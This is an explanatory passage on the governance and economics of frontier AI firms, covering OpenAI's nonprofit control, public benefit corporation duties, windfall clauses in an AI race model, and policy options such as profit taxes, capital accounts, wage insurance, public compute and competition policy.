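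A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. It appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. After the company's reorganisation in October 2025, the Foundation owned 26 per cent of it, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. At first, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, which made the Foundation a weaker check on the company than it would have been with separate directors.

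The Foundation could also keep control while giving up its income. Bracy (2026), writing for a coalition of more than 50 critical organisations, points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation's power comes from a special share, so it could sell its whole 26 per cent stake and still choose the board.

The OpenAI Foundation has so far given away very little of its wealth. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025 and made about $41 million in grants that year, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation had held these shares for only two months and could not easily sell them, so its grants over the next few years will be a better measure of its giving.

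### What a public-benefit company has to do

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' interests, the company's public purpose, and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. OpenAI says its duty is to advance its mission and consider the interests of everyone with a stake in the company.

These duties allow a board to accept lower profits but rarely require it to. Suppose Anthropic could earn $1 billion by raising its prices for hospitals. The directors could refuse because patients would suffer, or agree because the money would pay for safety research. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, either decision would normally stand if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duties, so a patient or a worker who lost a job could not. In a listed company,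 the shareholders who sue must hold about $2 million in shares. The law also does not set what share of profits a firm must give away, or who must receive it.

OpenAI has an additional obligation because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. California's attorney general allowed the reorganisation on the condition that the Foundation keep operating as a genuine nonprofit. A public official can therefore enforce part of OpenAI's promise, which would not be possible if OpenAI were only a public benefit corporation. Bracy reports that the attorney general's office has confirmed it is investigating OpenAI.

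### Promising to share a windfall

A windfall clause is a pledge to share extreme profits, which would make a firm's general purpose a specific obligation. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. In the model, each firm values the donated money the same whoever wins, so the firms compete only for what the winner keeps.

Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner must donate, and d the part of a dollar's value that firms feel they lose when the winner donates it instead of keeping it. The clause reduces each firm's enmity, e (how much it minds a rival's safe win), to

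e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

In the earlier example, the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If firms value a donated dollar at 80 cents, d is 0.2. Requiring the winner to donate half of the prize then lowers enmity to 0.5 × 0.5/0.9, or about 0.28, and the leader can raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.2/0.28, or about 0.72.

| Share of the prize donated | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
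| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Both firms gain from promising to give away most of the prize, because otherwise a disaster would probably destroy it. They gain more when the race is more dangerous. In a typical two-firm case, firms that do not yet know who is ahead would agree to donate the whole prize if they valued a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. With more competitors, they would agree at a lower value. A leader that later discovers its advantage would prefer a weaker promise, but would usually still prefer the original promise to none.

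That result covers the race itself, but the winner has the strongest reason to break the promise once the danger has passed, because it could then keep all the gains. A firm with extremely powerful AI might also disrupt any attempt to enforce the debt in court. If rivals expect the winner to break the promise, it gives them no reason to slow down.

OpenAI has already abandoned a similar promise. When it set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their money for the first investors, and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit. The 2025 reorganisation removed these caps. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, the caps might eventually have brought the nonprofit trillions of dollars. In partial compensation, the nonprofit received the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about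 17 per cent a year. Mowshowitz thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to share income, but this probably does little to slow the race. A windfall clause reduces the incentive to race because the same causes receive the money whichever firm wins. But if each founder chooses the causes and has more to give when Anthropic does well, a founder who cares about those causes still has a reason to want Anthropic to win.

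### Taxes, shares and public models

A tax on very large profits would work like a compulsory windfall clause. Amodei suggests that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments could pay a basic income out of taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. The main difficulty is finding income to tax. A tax on developers' profits would raise little while they make losses, so for now it would have to cover chip makers as well. A capital gains tax usually applies only when someone sells, and generally not to shares given to charity. If a co-founder of Anthropic gave four-fifths of a $20 billion holding to charity and later sold the rest, a 20 per cent tax would raise at most $0.8 billion.

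The usual objection to taxing capital, that it discourages investment, is weaker for rents. In the translation example, the owners of chips and power would supply them for $30 but receive $80, so a tax on the extra $50 would not stop them from supplying what already exists. But high rents also encourage investors to build more chip factories and power stations, and a tax they expected to last would weaken that incentive.

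Amodei also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone some investments. People would gain as profits and share prices rose, even if their wages fell. The accounts would have to be very large to replace a wage. Anthropic has put about 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Divided equally, that would come to about $200 for each American, or less than $9 for each person in the world. A government that bought shares for the accounts would also pay a price that already reflected the profits investors expected, so the public would earn unusually high returns only if AI firms did better than expected.

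If the government itself held shares in the AI developers it regulates, a safety rule that cut a developer's value by 10 per cent would cost the government money. It could avoid this conflict of interest by giving the shares directly to individuals or by taking non-voting shares, but voters who owned shares might still dislike the rule.

Wage insurance would help workers sooner. If it covered half of any fall in pay, a worker who went from a $20-an-hour job to a $14 one would receive $3 an hour. Amodei proposes it together with tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, and accepts that both would cost money and make markets less efficient. An employer might claim the incentive for keeping workers it never meant to dismiss. Wage insurance would not help people who cannot find another job.

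Public compute or a public model would distribute access to AI rather than money. Universities and small firms could use either one at cost, which would limit what private developers could charge them. But a government would have to pay for a new model every generation to stay near the frontier, and its project might add another competitor to the race. If chips were scarce, the government's purchases would raise their price, and part of the public money would go to chip makers as profit.

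Competition policy could lower prices without public spending, by blocking mergers or stopping a cloud company from favouring a developer it partly owns. CNAS asks the government to define acceptable levels of concentration at each stage of AI production. The main objection is that developers may race harder if there are more of them. Competition between developers also helps users less when chips are scarce, because chip owners can take much of the gain. In the translation example, replacing the single seller with several rivals saves the manufacturer $100 if chips are plentiful, but only $50 if the rivals bid the cost of inputs up to $80.

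Amodei's economic proposals would give other people more of the income from AI, but none of them would change who controls Anthropic. A basic income would not give its recipients a vote on which models a developer builds or how carefully it tests them.
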